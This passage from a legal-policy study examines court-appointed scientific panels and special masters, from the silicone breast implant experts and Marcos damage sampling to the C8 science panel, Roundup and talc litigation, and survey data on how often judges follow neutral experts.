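Pointer expected four individual reports, but the experts combined them after finding that they all agreed. Their November 1998 report had a chapter by each expert, with its own analysis and references. A shared introduction, executive summary and conclusion linked the chapters, and all four experts signed the whole report.

| Author and field | Main material | Finding |
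|---|---|---|
| Nancy Kerkvliet, toxicology | Animal studies | Most of the data indicate that silicone implants do not make autoimmune disease more common or more severe |
| Betty Diamond, immunology | Studies of the human immune system | Many studies were badly designed; women with implants show no general abnormality in their immune cells caused by silicone |
| Barbara Hulka, epidemiology | Comparisons of disease rates | No association with any connective tissue disease, or with all the definite ones combined |
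| Peter Tugwell, rheumatology | Studies of symptoms and diagnoses | Many studies had serious flaws; the complaints are common in the general population and show no features specific to silicone |

The experts had little help putting this together. Pointer had planned to appoint an administrative chair, but the parties objected. One expert volunteered to draft the executive summary, and another merged the word-processing files. John Kobayashi, a lawyer Pointer had appointed to represent the experts, wanted them to speak to each other only on a special telephone line with someone from his office listening. He hoped that attorney–client privilege might then protect the conversations. The experts found this awkward and soon used email and ordinary calls instead.

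The lack of a chair did little damage because the four answers were consistent. If Kerkvliet had found clear harm in animals and Hulka had found none in women, nobody would have had the task of deciding how much the animal results mattered.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be, because Hulka and Tugwell used similar epidemiological methods and the experts discussed their work with one another. Jones had avoided this by keeping his advisers' reports apart until they were finished, but he then had to reconcile partly inconsistent reports himself.

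One expert wished that Pointer had appointed two people from each field, so that every finding would rest on a consensus. That might have doubled the cost. A second expert in each field would have helped most with Diamond's and Kerkvliet's chapters, which relied on quite different kinds of evidence from the other two chapters.

The panel also lacked some expertise. A polymer chemist delivered a report only after the panel's experts had finished theirs. At least one of the experts thought the chemist's report no longer mattered, because they had found no disturbance of the immune system for chemistry to explain. Another would have liked a specialist in neurology or neuropsychiatric testing to judge how well some of the studies had measured symptoms.

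### Questioning the experts

The parties could examine Pointer's experts much more thoroughly than Jones's. In February 1999 each side could question each expert for up to three hours, with Pointer in the room, but had to submit its questions in advance. Most of the lawyers thought the procedure was fair, although the plaintiffs' lawyers complained that it made pointed questions less effective. In April the experts testified on video for eight days in a row, and the first expert's testimony took about three of those days.

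The plaintiffs also wanted the experts' notes, drafts and messages. The companies argued that these deserved the same protection as the deliberations of judges and arbitrators. Pointer disagreed, because the experts were witnesses and were not deciding the case. He ruled on the documents one by one and withheld some private notes that he thought would help no one. Few drafts remained. One expert had deliberately overwritten each version, and Pointer had told the panel that he wrote that way himself.

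Some of the experts were indignant. They had thought of the report as their main product and expected others to judge it on its scientific merits, although Pointer's original order had said they would give videotaped testimony. They were partly right about the report's importance. The videos were still not fully edited in March 2001, and by then many cases had settled and the written report was already influencing negotiations.

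Reisinger (1998), in *Court-Appointed Expert Panels*, preferred Jones's model, arguing that a preliminary hearing best balanced scientific certainty, the parties' control over their own cases, and impartial decisions. She was writing before Pointer's panel reported. Jones's approach was quick and avoided the risk that jurors would simply defer to a neutral panel. But almost all the plaintiffs' lawyers in Oregon, and several defense lawyers, felt they had not had a proper chance to question the advisers. The advisers' reports also decided more than a witness's testimony normally would.

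### A $500 payment

The February depositions led to the most serious challenge to the panel. One of the experts had told the selection panel about a $5,000 contribution from one defendant but had not told anyone about a $500 contribution from another. The plaintiffs' lawyers looked into this and found that the second company had also paid him $750 for attending a half-day conference. A foreign subsidiary of that company was also funding other work by a statistician who worked with him on the report, though neither that work nor the payments concerned breast implants.

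The Los Angeles Times' *Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict* identified the expert as Tugwell and the company as Bristol-Myers Squibb. A company spokeswoman said the contact could not have influenced his findings or the panel's. According to California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS: Are Panel's Findings Tainted?*, the plaintiffs also said he had agreed to take part in the company's research and had made these arrangements around the time the panel's report came out.

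In April 1999, about a week before the videotaped testimony, the plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove all four experts and withdraw the report. He refused. The screening form had worked for the $5,000, but under its instructions experts were supposed to report later changes to the selection panel, which had since dissolved. Pointer had also deliberately allowed the experts to deal with drug companies on other subjects, to avoid disrupting their normal work. He therefore thought it reasonable for Tugwell to believe that the contacts were allowed. Most of the contacts had taken place after the report was public, and Pointer found that they had not affected it.

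Pointer still let the plaintiffs question Tugwell about the payments on video. Rule 706 gives the parties a right to cross-examine, and Pointer accepted that there was at least an arguable appearance of bias. Tugwell wrote to him reserving the right to resign if anyone raised the allegations, but after tense discussions with his lawyer, Tugwell answered all the questions.

Pointer's decision looks sound given the sums and the dates. It is hard for a judge to know whether a payment has affected someone's judgment, but in this case there was other evidence, because Hulka had covered much of the same ground as Tugwell with similar methods and had also found no link. But the four experts had signed a single report, so a problem with one of them gave the plaintiffs a reason to attack all of it. Nobody had screened the statistician at all, a gap that Hooper and colleagues thought other courts should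 close.

The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued that private companies had created subtle biases throughout medicine by taking over much of the research funding that once came from public sources. If so, the court had no neutral scientists to appoint. Pointer replied that this view would rule out a large share of academics, perhaps including the best qualified. When a lawyer asked one of the experts whether colleagues had industry grants, the expert joked that many members of a faculty of 200 would lose their jobs without such grants.

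In his reply, Pointer explained why a court cannot easily avoid scientists with industry ties, but not whether those ties distort their work. Dividing the question among four specialists would do little to correct a bias that all four shared. A better test for such a bias is whether people with different funding and duties later reached the same answer.

### The finding and later research

The first such test came within months. Congress had asked the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, for a review. Its 1999 report, as summarized in California Healthline's *BREAST IMPLANTS: IOM Finds No Link to Systemic Disease*, acknowledged that some women with implants were very ill but found no evidence that the implants were the cause. The check was not completely independent, because the institute's committee relied on much of the same research as the court panel, and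 part of its task was to comment on the panel's report.

The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Study Finds No Conclusive Evidence that Breast Implants Affect Development* describes a 2004 paper based on one of the largest long-term studies of women with implants, which Congress requested in 1992. Many of the women reported connective tissue disorders, but two rheumatologists who examined their medical records considered few of the diagnoses likely. This casts some doubt on the relative risk of 1.24 that Greenlick had taken seriously in Oregon, because that figure came from the Hennekens study, which relied on women's own reports of their health.

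Critics thought the underlying studies were too weak to support such a firm answer. In 2000 Hulka and two colleagues published a meta-analysis (a pooling of results from many studies) that found no association. Lieberman and Zuckerman (2000), in *Do Breast Implants Cause Disease?*, described it as essentially the same analysis the panel had used, and pointed out that five of its 20 studies had not appeared in peer-reviewed journals. *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants?*, a critique from the same website, objected that the studies covered a few classic diseases but not the pain, memory loss and fatigue that women with implants most often reported. Only one study had included medical examinations, and it followed women who had had implants for less than two and a half years.

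The 2004 study addresses part of this criticism because specialists checked the records, and it supports the panel's conclusion about recognized diseases. The panel's conclusion about atypical disease is harder to test because researchers had no agreed definition of that condition.

### What the question left out

Pointer told his experts not to consider purely local injuries, such as disfigurement, tenderness and capsular contracture, in which the scar tissue around an implant tightens and hardens. Jones likewise separated the claims about local injuries and left them for trial. This division made sense because the scientific dispute was about systemic disease. The Institute of Medicine found that implants were prone to rupture and hardening, so a woman could have a strong claim for a local injury even if the panel was right about everything it considered.

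The panel's findings were easy to read too broadly. The panel had judged only whether existing research gave a basis for linking implants to connective tissue diseases and immune system problems, but in December 1998 the New York Times reported the findings under the headline "Panel Can't Link Breast Implants to Any Diseases".

Cancer was among the topics the science panel had not studied. The selection panel had considered adding an oncologist and decided against it. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. Doctors now call it BIA-ALCL and associate it mainly with implants with a textured surface. It has led to newer lawsuits, including a federal multidistrict litigation (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Allergan Biocell Textured Breast Implants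 Management Orders*). In the parallel state cases, each side's possible test cases included two women with the lymphoma (Superior Court of New Jersey, *In re Allergan Biocell Textured Breast Implant Products Liability Litigation*, 2025).

The Oregon advisers had come closer to this subject. One of the plaintiffs' experts cited tumors in mice to argue that silicone might cause cancers of the immune system. Stenzel-Poore replied that there was no conclusive evidence that the mouse tumors had a human equivalent, and Jones agreed. He also said he would exclude claims for distress over a fear of cancer. The later discovery concerns a particular kind of lymphoma that seems to depend more on an implant's surface than on the gel inside it, so it doesn't show that Stenzel-Poore misjudged the evidence of 1996.

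A broader question would probably not have led Pointer's panel to the lymphoma either. Pointer had asked the experts to review existing research, and in 1998 there was hardly any on this disease. He could have asked them to list the possible harms that nobody had yet studied properly, so that later courts and patients would know where the report offered no reassurance.

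## Can one delegated finding settle thousands of injury claims?

The breast implant panels dealt with general causation, so even after a perfect answer, thousands of women would still have had to prove that implants had caused their own illnesses. Some courts have tried to resolve more with a single finding. In a human rights suit against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, a judge used a random sample to set damages for almost 10,000 people. A chemical company and its neighbors agreed to accept whatever a panel of epidemiologists decided. In the Johnson & Johnson talc litigation, a special master screened expert evidence on which tens of thousands of claims depended. These methods can answer a question about a whole group, but using that answer to decide one person's claim is much harder.

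### From 137 claims to 9,541

In the Marcos case, the same jury sat for three separate trials. According to *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos* (Fletcher, 1996), the jurors first found the Estate liable for torture, summary executions and disappearances by Philippine military and paramilitary forces. They could find it liable if Marcos had ordered or aided the abuses, or had known of them and failed to use his power to stop them. In 1994 the jury awarded $1.2 billion in exemplary damages, which are meant to deter others. It still had to decide how much compensation the victims and their families should receive.

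The class members had filed 10,059 claim forms. The judge rejected 518 as invalid on their face, and a computer picked 137 of the remaining 9,541 at random. James Dannemiller, the plaintiffs' statistician, chose the size of the sample. He wanted to estimate the share of valid claims to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for this is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ 0.05²

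Here p is the share of claims expected to be valid. If p is 50%, the most cautious assumption, the formula gives a sample of 384 claims. Dannemiller thought a sample of about 136 would be enough because he expected most of the claims to be valid. Setting p at 90% gives a figure close to his.

Sol Schreiber, who was both special master and court-appointed expert, supervised the depositions of the 137 claimants in the Philippines. The Estate chose not to attend any of them. For each claim, Schreiber checked whether the abuse met the definitions the jury had used, whether military or paramilitary forces were involved, and whether it happened between September 1972 and February 1986. He recommended rejecting six claims and proposed awards for the other 131. He then extended the results to everyone else:

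| | Torture | Summary execution | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims left after the first screening | 5,193 | 3,404 | 944 |
| After subtracting 5% as invalid | 4,933 | 3,234 | 897 |
| After subtracting valid claims in the sample | 4,869 | 3,184 | 880 |
| Average award in the sample | $51,719 | $128,515 | $107,853 |
| Award to claimants outside the sample | $251,819,811 | $409,191,760 | $94,910,640 |
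| Awards to the sample | $3,310,000 | $6,425,767 | $1,833,515 |
| Total | $255,129,811 | $415,617,527 | $96,744,155 |

The three totals add up to $767,491,493. The six rejected claims were 4.4% of the sample, which Schreiber rounded up to 5%, in the Estate's favor.

With a sample of this size, an estimate of 4.4% means the true share of invalid claims could reasonably have been anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Each percentage point was worth about $8 million, so if the true share was 9%, the Estate would have overpaid by roughly $32 million, or 4% of the total. The average awards may have been less reliable, especially for disappearances, where 17 awards set the amount for 880 other claims. But the Estate did not question the averages until its reply brief on appeal, and the court refused to consider an argument raised so late.

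### What the jury changed

The jury received Schreiber's report and heard testimony from him and the sampled claimants. The judge told the jurors that they could accept, modify or reject his recommendations. After five days they rejected two of the 137 claims, while Schreiber had rejected six. They also changed his proposed amounts in 46 instances, 34 of them downward, mostly by reducing lost earnings.

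However, the jury adopted Schreiber's awards for the 9,404 claimants outside the sample, who had most of the money at stake. Those awards depended on averages of the same amounts the jury had just changed, and on a 5% rejection rate, although the jury had rejected 1.5% of the sample claims. The jury's corrections therefore did not carry over to these claimants. Applying them would have raised the total by counting more claims as valid, but reduced it by using lower earnings.

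The Estate appealed, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the method two to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, called it "unorthodox" and agreed that it raised serious questions of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures. She weighed the Estate's interest and the risk of error against the interests of the claimants and the courts. The Estate had reason to care only about the total it paid, not who received it. Sampling added some risk of error, but claimants had signed their forms under penalty of perjury. Trying 9,541 claims individually would have occupied the court for years, and the damages probably exceeded the Estate's known assets anyway.

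This argument works because, under the plaintiffs' plan for dividing the money, all 9,404 claimants outside the sample could share in the award, including any whose claims were false. A false claimant would therefore take money mainly from genuine victims. Fletcher acknowledged that the victims might have a stronger objection than the Estate, but none had raised it.

Judge Pamela Rymer dissented. She accepted that Marcos had harmed many people, but "the question is which people, and how much." She thought the Estate was entitled to a real trial on that question, and that the trial judge should not have certified the class if it was too large for such a trial.

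Rymer also described a weakness in the sample. When the plaintiffs' lawyers could not reach someone on the first random list, they moved to a second list and then a third. They completed 124 depositions from the first list and 13 from the others. People who had invented a claim may have been harder to find, so replacing them could make the claims look more reliable than they were. If all 13 people replaced had made false claims, the invalid share could have been as high as 14%. That assumption is extreme, and the Estate was in a weak position to object because it had skipped every deposition. But a random sample is less useful if the people who drop out differ from those who stay.

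### The question *Cimino* left out

An asbestos case in Texas had apparently helped persuade the trial judge in *Hilao*. The Texas judge, Robert Parker, had about 2,300 claims from insulation and construction workers and their families. He calculated that trying them in groups of ten, one group a week, would take four and a half years. In 1998, two years after *Hilao*, the Fifth Circuit rejected the plan he used instead.

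In *Cimino v. Raymark Industries, Inc* (Garwood, 1998), one jury spent about eight weeks on issues common to all the claims, such as when the manufacturers should have known of the danger, and on the full cases of ten representatives. Two other juries then set damages in 160 cases drawn at random from five disease groups. The remaining 2,128 plaintiffs were each to receive the average award for their disease.

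| Disease | Cases in the class | Cases in the sample | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesothelioma | 32 | 15 | $1,224,333 |
| Lung cancer | 186 | 25 | $545,200 |
| Other cancers | 58 | 20 | $917,785 |
| Asbestosis | 1,050 | 50 | $543,783 |
| Pleural disease | 972 | 50 | $558,900 |

Twelve of the 160 sampled plaintiffs received nothing, and Parker reduced the awards in 35 cases. A plaintiff outside the sample who would have lost at trial would still have received the average award. Pleural disease affects the lining of the lungs and is usually less serious than lung cancer, yet its average award was slightly higher, which makes it an odd figure to apply to more than 900 further claims.

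Parker held a one-day hearing on whether the sample represented the other cases. A statistician compared the sample with those cases on 12 characteristics, including age, smoking and trade, and found a close match. The plaintiffs' lawyers had supplied his data and decided which disease group each case belonged to. Asked what "total years of exposure" meant, he said he would be guessing. None of the experts claimed that damages in the sample were typical of those in the remaining cases, although the averages depended on this.

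The plan had a larger gap on exposure. Parker had planned for a jury to decide which trades at 22 worksites had been exposed to which companies' asbestos in each decade. Instead, the parties agreed that "some" workers in each trade had been exposed enough to cause asbestosis, and that products of Pittsburgh Corning, the main appellant, had been at the sites from 1962 to 1982. For purposes of the plan, they assigned the company 10% of the responsibility, but it kept its objections. Parker told the damages juries to assume that every plaintiff had been exposed enough to become ill.

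So no jury had decided whether Pittsburgh Corning's asbestos had harmed any of the 160 people in the sample. The Fifth Circuit reversed the 143 judgments against the company in those cases, along with five test judgments for plaintiffs outside the sample. Garwood held that Texas law requires proof of causation and damages for "individuals, not groups", and that the Constitution gives the company the right to a jury trial on both. A large backlog did not change either requirement. If asbestos claims needed a different system, Congress would have to create it.

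The court distinguished *Hilao* because that case did not involve state law and nobody there seemed to have raised the right to a jury. It added that it agreed with the thrust of Rymer's dissent. I think the court could also have put more emphasis on a factual difference between the cases, if only to explain why *Hilao* is easier to defend.

 

In the first of the three *Hilao* trials, the jury linked Marcos to abuses by the military. Each deposition then tested whether a particular person's account fitted that finding. The *Cimino* sample measured how ill people were and how much they had lost, but the companies mainly disputed whose asbestos was responsible.

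Judge Reynaldo Garza agreed with the result in *Cimino*, but according to *Complex Litigation*, a notice from the University of Texas, his separate opinion suggested that a properly designed plan could still use sampling. The Supreme Court has since taken a similar middle position. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it rejected what it called "Trial by Formula" for the back pay of 1.5 million employees because Wal-Mart was entitled to present its defenses to each claim, as Law and the Workplace explains. But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let workers at a pork plant use average times for putting on protective gear, because their employer had kept no records and each worker could have relied on the same averages in an individual suit.

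### Three epidemiologists and 69,000 blood samples

A scientific panel can settle a question for a large group if the parties agree to be bound by its answer before they know it. DuPont and people living near its Washington Works plant in West Virginia did this in a settlement that a state court approved in 2005. The plant used C8, also called PFOA, to make Teflon. The chemical stays in the human body for years, and it had contaminated the drinking water of nearly 80,000 people.

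The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, whom the Vermont Department of Health lists as Kyle Steenland of Emory University, David Savitz of Brown University, and Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. For each disease, they had to decide whether there was a "probable link", meaning that a connection with C8 among the class members was more likely than not. Stranch (2022), in *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co*, sets out the consequences:

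- If the panel found a probable link, class members with the disease could sue, and DuPont would not contest general causation. It could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness.
- If the panel found no probable link, class members could never sue DuPont over that disease, even if later research showed a connection.

The class members also gave up the right to sue during the panel's seven years of work. According to the Southern District of Ohio, the federal court that later handled the claims, they got DuPont's promise on general causation in return.

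The C8 panel could carry out new studies, which DuPont had to fund, whereas Pointer's breast implant experts could only review existing research. The panel also had unusually good data because the class voted to make each member's cash payment depend on a medical examination. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) reports that 69,030 people gave blood samples and medical histories in 2005 and 2006. The panel's follow-up study of cancer covered 28,541 residents and 3,713 plant workers. The panel used data on the plant's emissions, wind, river and groundwater flow, and home addresses to estimate each person's past exposure, and added workplace exposure for the workers.

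In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, high cholesterol, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis (a bowel disease), and pregnancy-induced high blood pressure, including preeclampsia. It found no probable link for about 50 others.

Some of these decisions were close. Testicular cancer is rare, and the highest exposure group in one of the panel's studies had only six cases. The relative risk for that group was 3.0 by one method of analysis and 6.7 by another. The evidence on prostate cancer was inconsistent. In one study, men with more C8 in their blood had relative risks of 1.5 to 1.7 compared with the lowest quarter, but in another the result depended on the method. A scientist could have called this evidence suggestive and waited for more, but the settlement required a yes or a no. The panel found no probable link, and every class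 member with prostate cancer lost the right to sue.

### What had DuPont agreed to?

About 3,500 people with linked diseases sued, and the federal courts gathered the cases before Judge Edmund Sargus in Ohio. The parties then disagreed about what the panel's findings had settled. DuPont argued that the panel had found higher risks only in the most heavily exposed groups. It wanted each plaintiff to prove how much C8 they had taken in and that this amount could cause their disease. The plaintiffs replied that whether a given dose can cause a disease is part of general causation, which DuPont had promised not to contest.

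The panel's figures show why this dispute mattered. One of its analyses estimated the relative risk of kidney cancer for Ohio residents at different levels of exposure. The last column below applies the relative-risk formula from the breast implant cases.

| Estimated exposure | Relative risk of kidney cancer | Chance that C8 caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 2.0 | 50% |
| High | 2.0 | 50% |
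| Medium | 1.2 | 17% |
| Low | 0.8 | No sign of an effect |

These estimates are rough, and a second method gave a less regular pattern. But taken at face value, they suggest that a lightly exposed plaintiff would have found it very hard to prove causation without the panel's finding.

Sargus ruled for the plaintiffs in late 2014. Under the settlement, the panel assessed class members as a group, and a class member was anyone who had drunk water with at least 0.05 parts per billion of C8 for a year or more. Anyone who met that definition and had a linked disease could rely on the finding. Sargus added that, under DuPont's argument, a woman with a disease on the "no probable link" list could also reject the panel's finding by saying that her own exposure was unusually high. DuPont could not hold her to the finding while escaping it in other cases.

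The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief* that Sargus had confused general with specific causation, seriously harming companies that face such suits. The objection has some force, because a finding about the whole class is weak evidence about someone at the bottom of the exposure range. But Sargus's reading fits the contract better, because DuPont accepted one threshold for everybody when it could have asked for a minimum dose for each disease.

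### Three verdicts, then a settlement

The court and the parties picked six cases, three chosen by each side, for early "bellwether" trials, which are meant to show how similar claims would fare. The first trial was of a case DuPont had chosen, and the jury awarded Carla Bartlett $1.6 million for kidney cancer. DuPont lost the next trial too, settled the other bellwether cases, and then lost a third trial. In February 2017, while its appeal in the Bartlett case was pending, DuPont agreed to settle the remaining claims for about $671 million. The appeals court therefore never decided in that case whether Sargus had read the earlier settlement correctly.

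New claims followed as more class members became ill. Travis Abbott had drunk contaminated water since he was six and had developed testicular cancer twice. At his trial in 2020, Sargus treated some elements of negligence as already decided by the three earlier verdicts. He also barred DuPont from arguing that Abbott's exposure was too low to cause his cancers. DuPont's witnesses could still discuss the level of C8 in his blood and other possible causes. The jury awarded Abbott $40 million, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the judgment, with one judge dissenting in part. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. Certpool's *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Travis Abbott, et ux* (2023) records that Justice Thomas dissented from that decision and Justice Kavanaugh would have taken the case.

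Sargus had tried Abbott's case together with that of the Swartzes, a couple who blamed C8 for the wife's kidney cancer. The jurors could not agree on the Swartzes' claims, which ended in a mistrial. Abbott and Mrs. Swartz both had diseases on the panel's list, so specific causation could still matter a great deal after the panel had finished.

### Why a judge doubted the Roundup panel

In June 2020 Bayer proposed a similar panel for future claims that its weedkiller Roundup causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Five scientists would decide whether Roundup could cause the disease and, if so, at what minimum exposure. An answer to that second question would have avoided much of the C8 dispute. The panel's answers would bind Bayer and a class of people who had used Roundup but had not yet sued, many of whom were still healthy. Class members could not sue while the panel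 worked, and they would give up punitive damages.

Judge Vince Chhabria, who was handling the federal Roundup cases in California, wrote in July 2020 that he was inclined to reject the plan. He doubted that a court could lawfully transfer the question of general causation from judges and juries to a panel. He also asked why Roundup users would want a panel to decide this instead of a jury, since plaintiffs had won all three trials held by then. Because the scientific evidence could change, he imagined a panel that cleared Roundup in 2023, a strong study that contradicted it in 2028, and a person diagnosed in 2030. That person would have no claim because they had not opted out of a settlement ten years earlier.

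The C8 settlement carried the same risk for anyone with a disease on the "no probable link" list. But its class members had a clearer idea of what they were agreeing to, because they lived in specific water districts, knew their water was contaminated, and received money and medical tests. A healthy gardener who sees a legal notice about Roundup has little reason to read it, so silence is weak evidence of consent.

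Bayer withdrew the plan within days. In 2021 it offered a revised version in which the panel's conclusions would be non-binding but could be used as evidence at trial. Chhabria rejected it. He thought the company wanted a panel because juries had sided with the plaintiffs' experts, and he worried that jurors would give the panel's conclusions too much weight. His suspicion about the motive was reasonable, but the juries were not necessarily better judges of the science than a neutral panel would have been.

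### A master revisits her own rulings

The women suing Johnson & Johnson say its talcum powder caused their ovarian cancer. Some of their experts also say the talc contained asbestos, a known cause of the disease. The company denies both claims. In 2020, Judge Freda Wolfson, who was handling the federal cases in New Jersey, limited what several of the experts could say but allowed the central testimony that talc can cause ovarian cancer.

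Wolfson later retired, and Judge Michael Shipp took over. He let the company challenge the experts again, because researchers had published new studies and the rule on expert testimony had changed in December 2023. In June 2025 the court appointed Wolfson as special master to reexamine the questions she had decided as a judge.

She was in some ways an obvious choice, because she knew the record and, unlike most masters, had long experience as a judge. But a person reviewing her own work may find it hard to see what she missed the first time. If she reaches the same answer twice, that is also weaker confirmation than a second judge agreeing with her. The parties could object to her recommendations and have Shipp consider the disputed points himself.

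On January 20, 2026, Wolfson issued a 658-page report on 17 motions. She recommended letting the plaintiffs' case on general causation go forward and reserved some points for later. In a July report, she recommended against a key test for asbestos in the talc. Without that test, the plaintiffs would have to rely more heavily on studies of talc users.

Wolfson's January recommendation did less for the plaintiffs than a probable link finding did for people exposed to C8. She had decided that the experts' methods were reliable enough for a jury to hear their testimony, but a jury could still reject their conclusions. If she had recommended excluding all the evidence on general causation and Shipp had agreed, every federal case could have failed, but a recommendation in the plaintiffs' favor did not win any of their cases.

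### The missing link to individual women

Each woman also had to show that talc had caused her own cancer. Two experts testified on this question, called specific causation, in May 2026, but the plaintiffs later withdrew them. On July 22 the court ordered the plaintiffs to show why it should not dismiss the remaining claims. Chapman (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement to end marathon legal fight*, reports that the order came after the plaintiffs' witnesses could not directly link the company's product to cancer.

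A plaintiff can have respectable evidence on general causation and still struggle with this step. Many studies that compared women with and without ovarian cancer have put the relative risk from talc at around 1.3. If that figure is right and reflects a real effect, talc can cause ovarian cancer, but by the same formula the chance that it caused any one user's cancer is only 23%. An expert would need further evidence about the individual woman to put the chance above 50%.

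Doctors sometimes identify the cause of a patient's illness by ruling out the other possible causes. This works better when a disease has only a few causes and tests can identify them. Most ovarian cancers have no known cause, so an expert can rule out an inherited mutation and still be unable to say that talc is the most likely explanation. People with testicular cancer and heavy exposure to C8 had a stronger case, because a relative risk of 3 implies a 67% chance that C8 caused the cancer, before anyone looks at the individual.

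On July 27, five days after the order, Johnson & Johnson announced that it had agreed to pay $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian cancer claims, if at least 95% of the claimants take part. The first payment, up to $3 billion, is due in 2027, and nothing more is due until 2028. Erik Haas, who runs the company's litigation, said the order had required plaintiffs to produce evidence "that does not exist". Law360's *J&J, Ovarian Cancer Talc Claimants Unveil $5.5B Global Deal* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers called the agreement "long-delayed justice".

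The company had strong reasons to settle even though the federal cases were going in its favor. The plaintiffs could have found new experts or appealed a dismissal, and a federal dismissal would not have ended the cases in state courts, where judges make their own rulings on expert evidence. Johnson & Johnson had also failed in 2025 to resolve the claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy, under a plan worth about $9 billion. The new offer is well below that figure, and the 95% condition leaves the final decision to the women.

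## How often do courts follow masters and neutral experts?

Most of the disputes described so far reached an appeals court or the newspapers, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. Researchers who surveyed judges and searched court dockets found that judges rarely appoint masters or neutral experts, but usually follow the advice of those they do appoint. In one survey, the outcome matched the neutral expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases. In a later study, judges almost never rejected a master's report. Neither result measures how often the experts and masters were right.

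### What judges said about neutral experts

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, studied why judges so rarely use Rule 706. They sent a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. Of these, 86 (20%) had appointed an expert, just over half of them only once and only four in ten or more cases. Cecil and Willging estimated a total of about 225 appointments, far more than they could find in published opinions, where only 47 cases involved an appointment or discussed one at length.

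They then interviewed 68 of the 86 judges by telephone. The judges had most often appointed doctors (24 cases), engineers (15) and accountants (12). The doctors usually helped resolve a conflict between the parties' experts, while the engineers mostly explained the technology in patent and trade secret cases.

Of the 385 judges who answered, 87% thought neutral experts could help in at least some cases. Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges, including 18 who had never appointed an expert, why appointments were still rare, and judges could give more than one reason.

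| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| Few cases need such unusual help | 50 |
| Respect for the adversary system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
| Difficulty paying the expert | 14 |
| The judge sees the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure | 11 |

Timing matters most in jury trials, because a judge cannot easily send the jurors home for weeks while an expert prepares. Twenty-one judges had appointed an expert just before or during a trial without a jury, but only one had done so that late in a jury case. The parties seldom suggest an appointment earlier. In 54 of 61 cases, the judge raised the idea.

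The judges also reported that the court had resolved the disputed issue in line with the expert's advice in 51 of 58 cases, including seven jury trials. In two cases the outcome differed from the advice because the judge decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. In the remaining five, the expert had only explained the subject or the judge had combined the expert's information with other evidence.

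The figure of 51 overstates the experts' influence. Twenty-one of those judges volunteered that the expert's opinion was not the only factor, or even the main one, and seven of their cases had settled. Judges also tend to appoint an expert when the parties' evidence is missing or evenly balanced, so almost any neutral opinion will tip the result. The judges were reporting on their own decisions, and on experts they had often found through personal or professional contacts.

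Judges described 12 jury cases, and they doubted in only three that the neutral expert's testimony had dominated. In one group of cases, a doctor examined many workers who blamed their illnesses on working conditions. The juries followed the doctor's finding on every worker, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant. But laboratory experiments had not found that jurors give extra weight to a court's expert, and the jury in *Monolithic* disagreed with the neutral expert on several patent claims.

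### A national count of special masters

In *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity*, Willging, Hooper and colleagues (2000) searched the docket entries of 445,729 federal civil cases that ended in fiscal years 1997 and 1998. They found 1,506 cases with a term such as "special master" or "court-appointed expert" and drew a random sample of 136. A judge or party had formally considered an appointment in about 2.7 cases per 1,000, and judges had made one in fewer than 2 per 1,000. These are minimum figures because some judges appoint settlement masters without recording it on the docket.

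Appointments came up more often in some technical fields:

| Type of case | Cases per 1,000 in which someone formally considered an appointment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane injuries | 27 | 7 to 68 |
| Environmental | 24 | 8 to 56 |
| Patent | 21 | 9 to 40 |
| Antitrust | 17 | 2 to 59 |
| Product liability injuries | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| All cases | 2.7 | 2.3 to 3.2 |

The intervals are wide because the sample contained only a few cases of each type, so the order of the first four means little.

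Willging and colleagues based most of their analysis on 80 cases, leaving out some groups such as foreclosures and suits in which a party had no lawyer. Of the 94 proposals to appoint someone, judges made 54%, plaintiffs 15%, defendants 14%, and both sides together 15%. Judges went ahead with 79% of unopposed proposals but 43% of opposed ones.

Parties had less success opposing an expert after the judge had made the appointment. In Cecil and Willging's interviews, 16 of 68 appointments of experts had met formal opposition, and some parties had asked an appeals court to step in. Every challenge to the judge's authority to make the appointment failed. The sample excludes cases in which a judge yielded to opposition and appointed nobody.

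Willging and colleagues also recorded what judges did with 58 masters' reports. One report could contain findings, conclusions and recommendations, so it may count in more than one row.

| Part of the report | Adopted | Modified | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings of fact | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Conclusions of law | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Recommendations | 30 | 9 | 2 |

A party that feared a master's influence therefore had a much better chance of preventing the appointment than of getting a judge to reject the report.

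These cases ended before the 2003 change to de novo review, so the high adoption rate partly reflects what the old rule required. The table also covers only reports that a judge acted on. Judges had formally reviewed 24 of the 38 first reports for which the researchers had information. Some of the other 14 may have gone unreviewed because the cases settled first.

One of the researchers also read the files and rated how much each master had affected the outcome. Of 63 appointments, ten seemed to have determined the outcome, 22 to have influenced it substantially, and 12 to have had no influence. Many masters never addressed the question that decided the case because they were managing discovery or helping with a settlement.

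### Repeat appointments in multidistrict litigation

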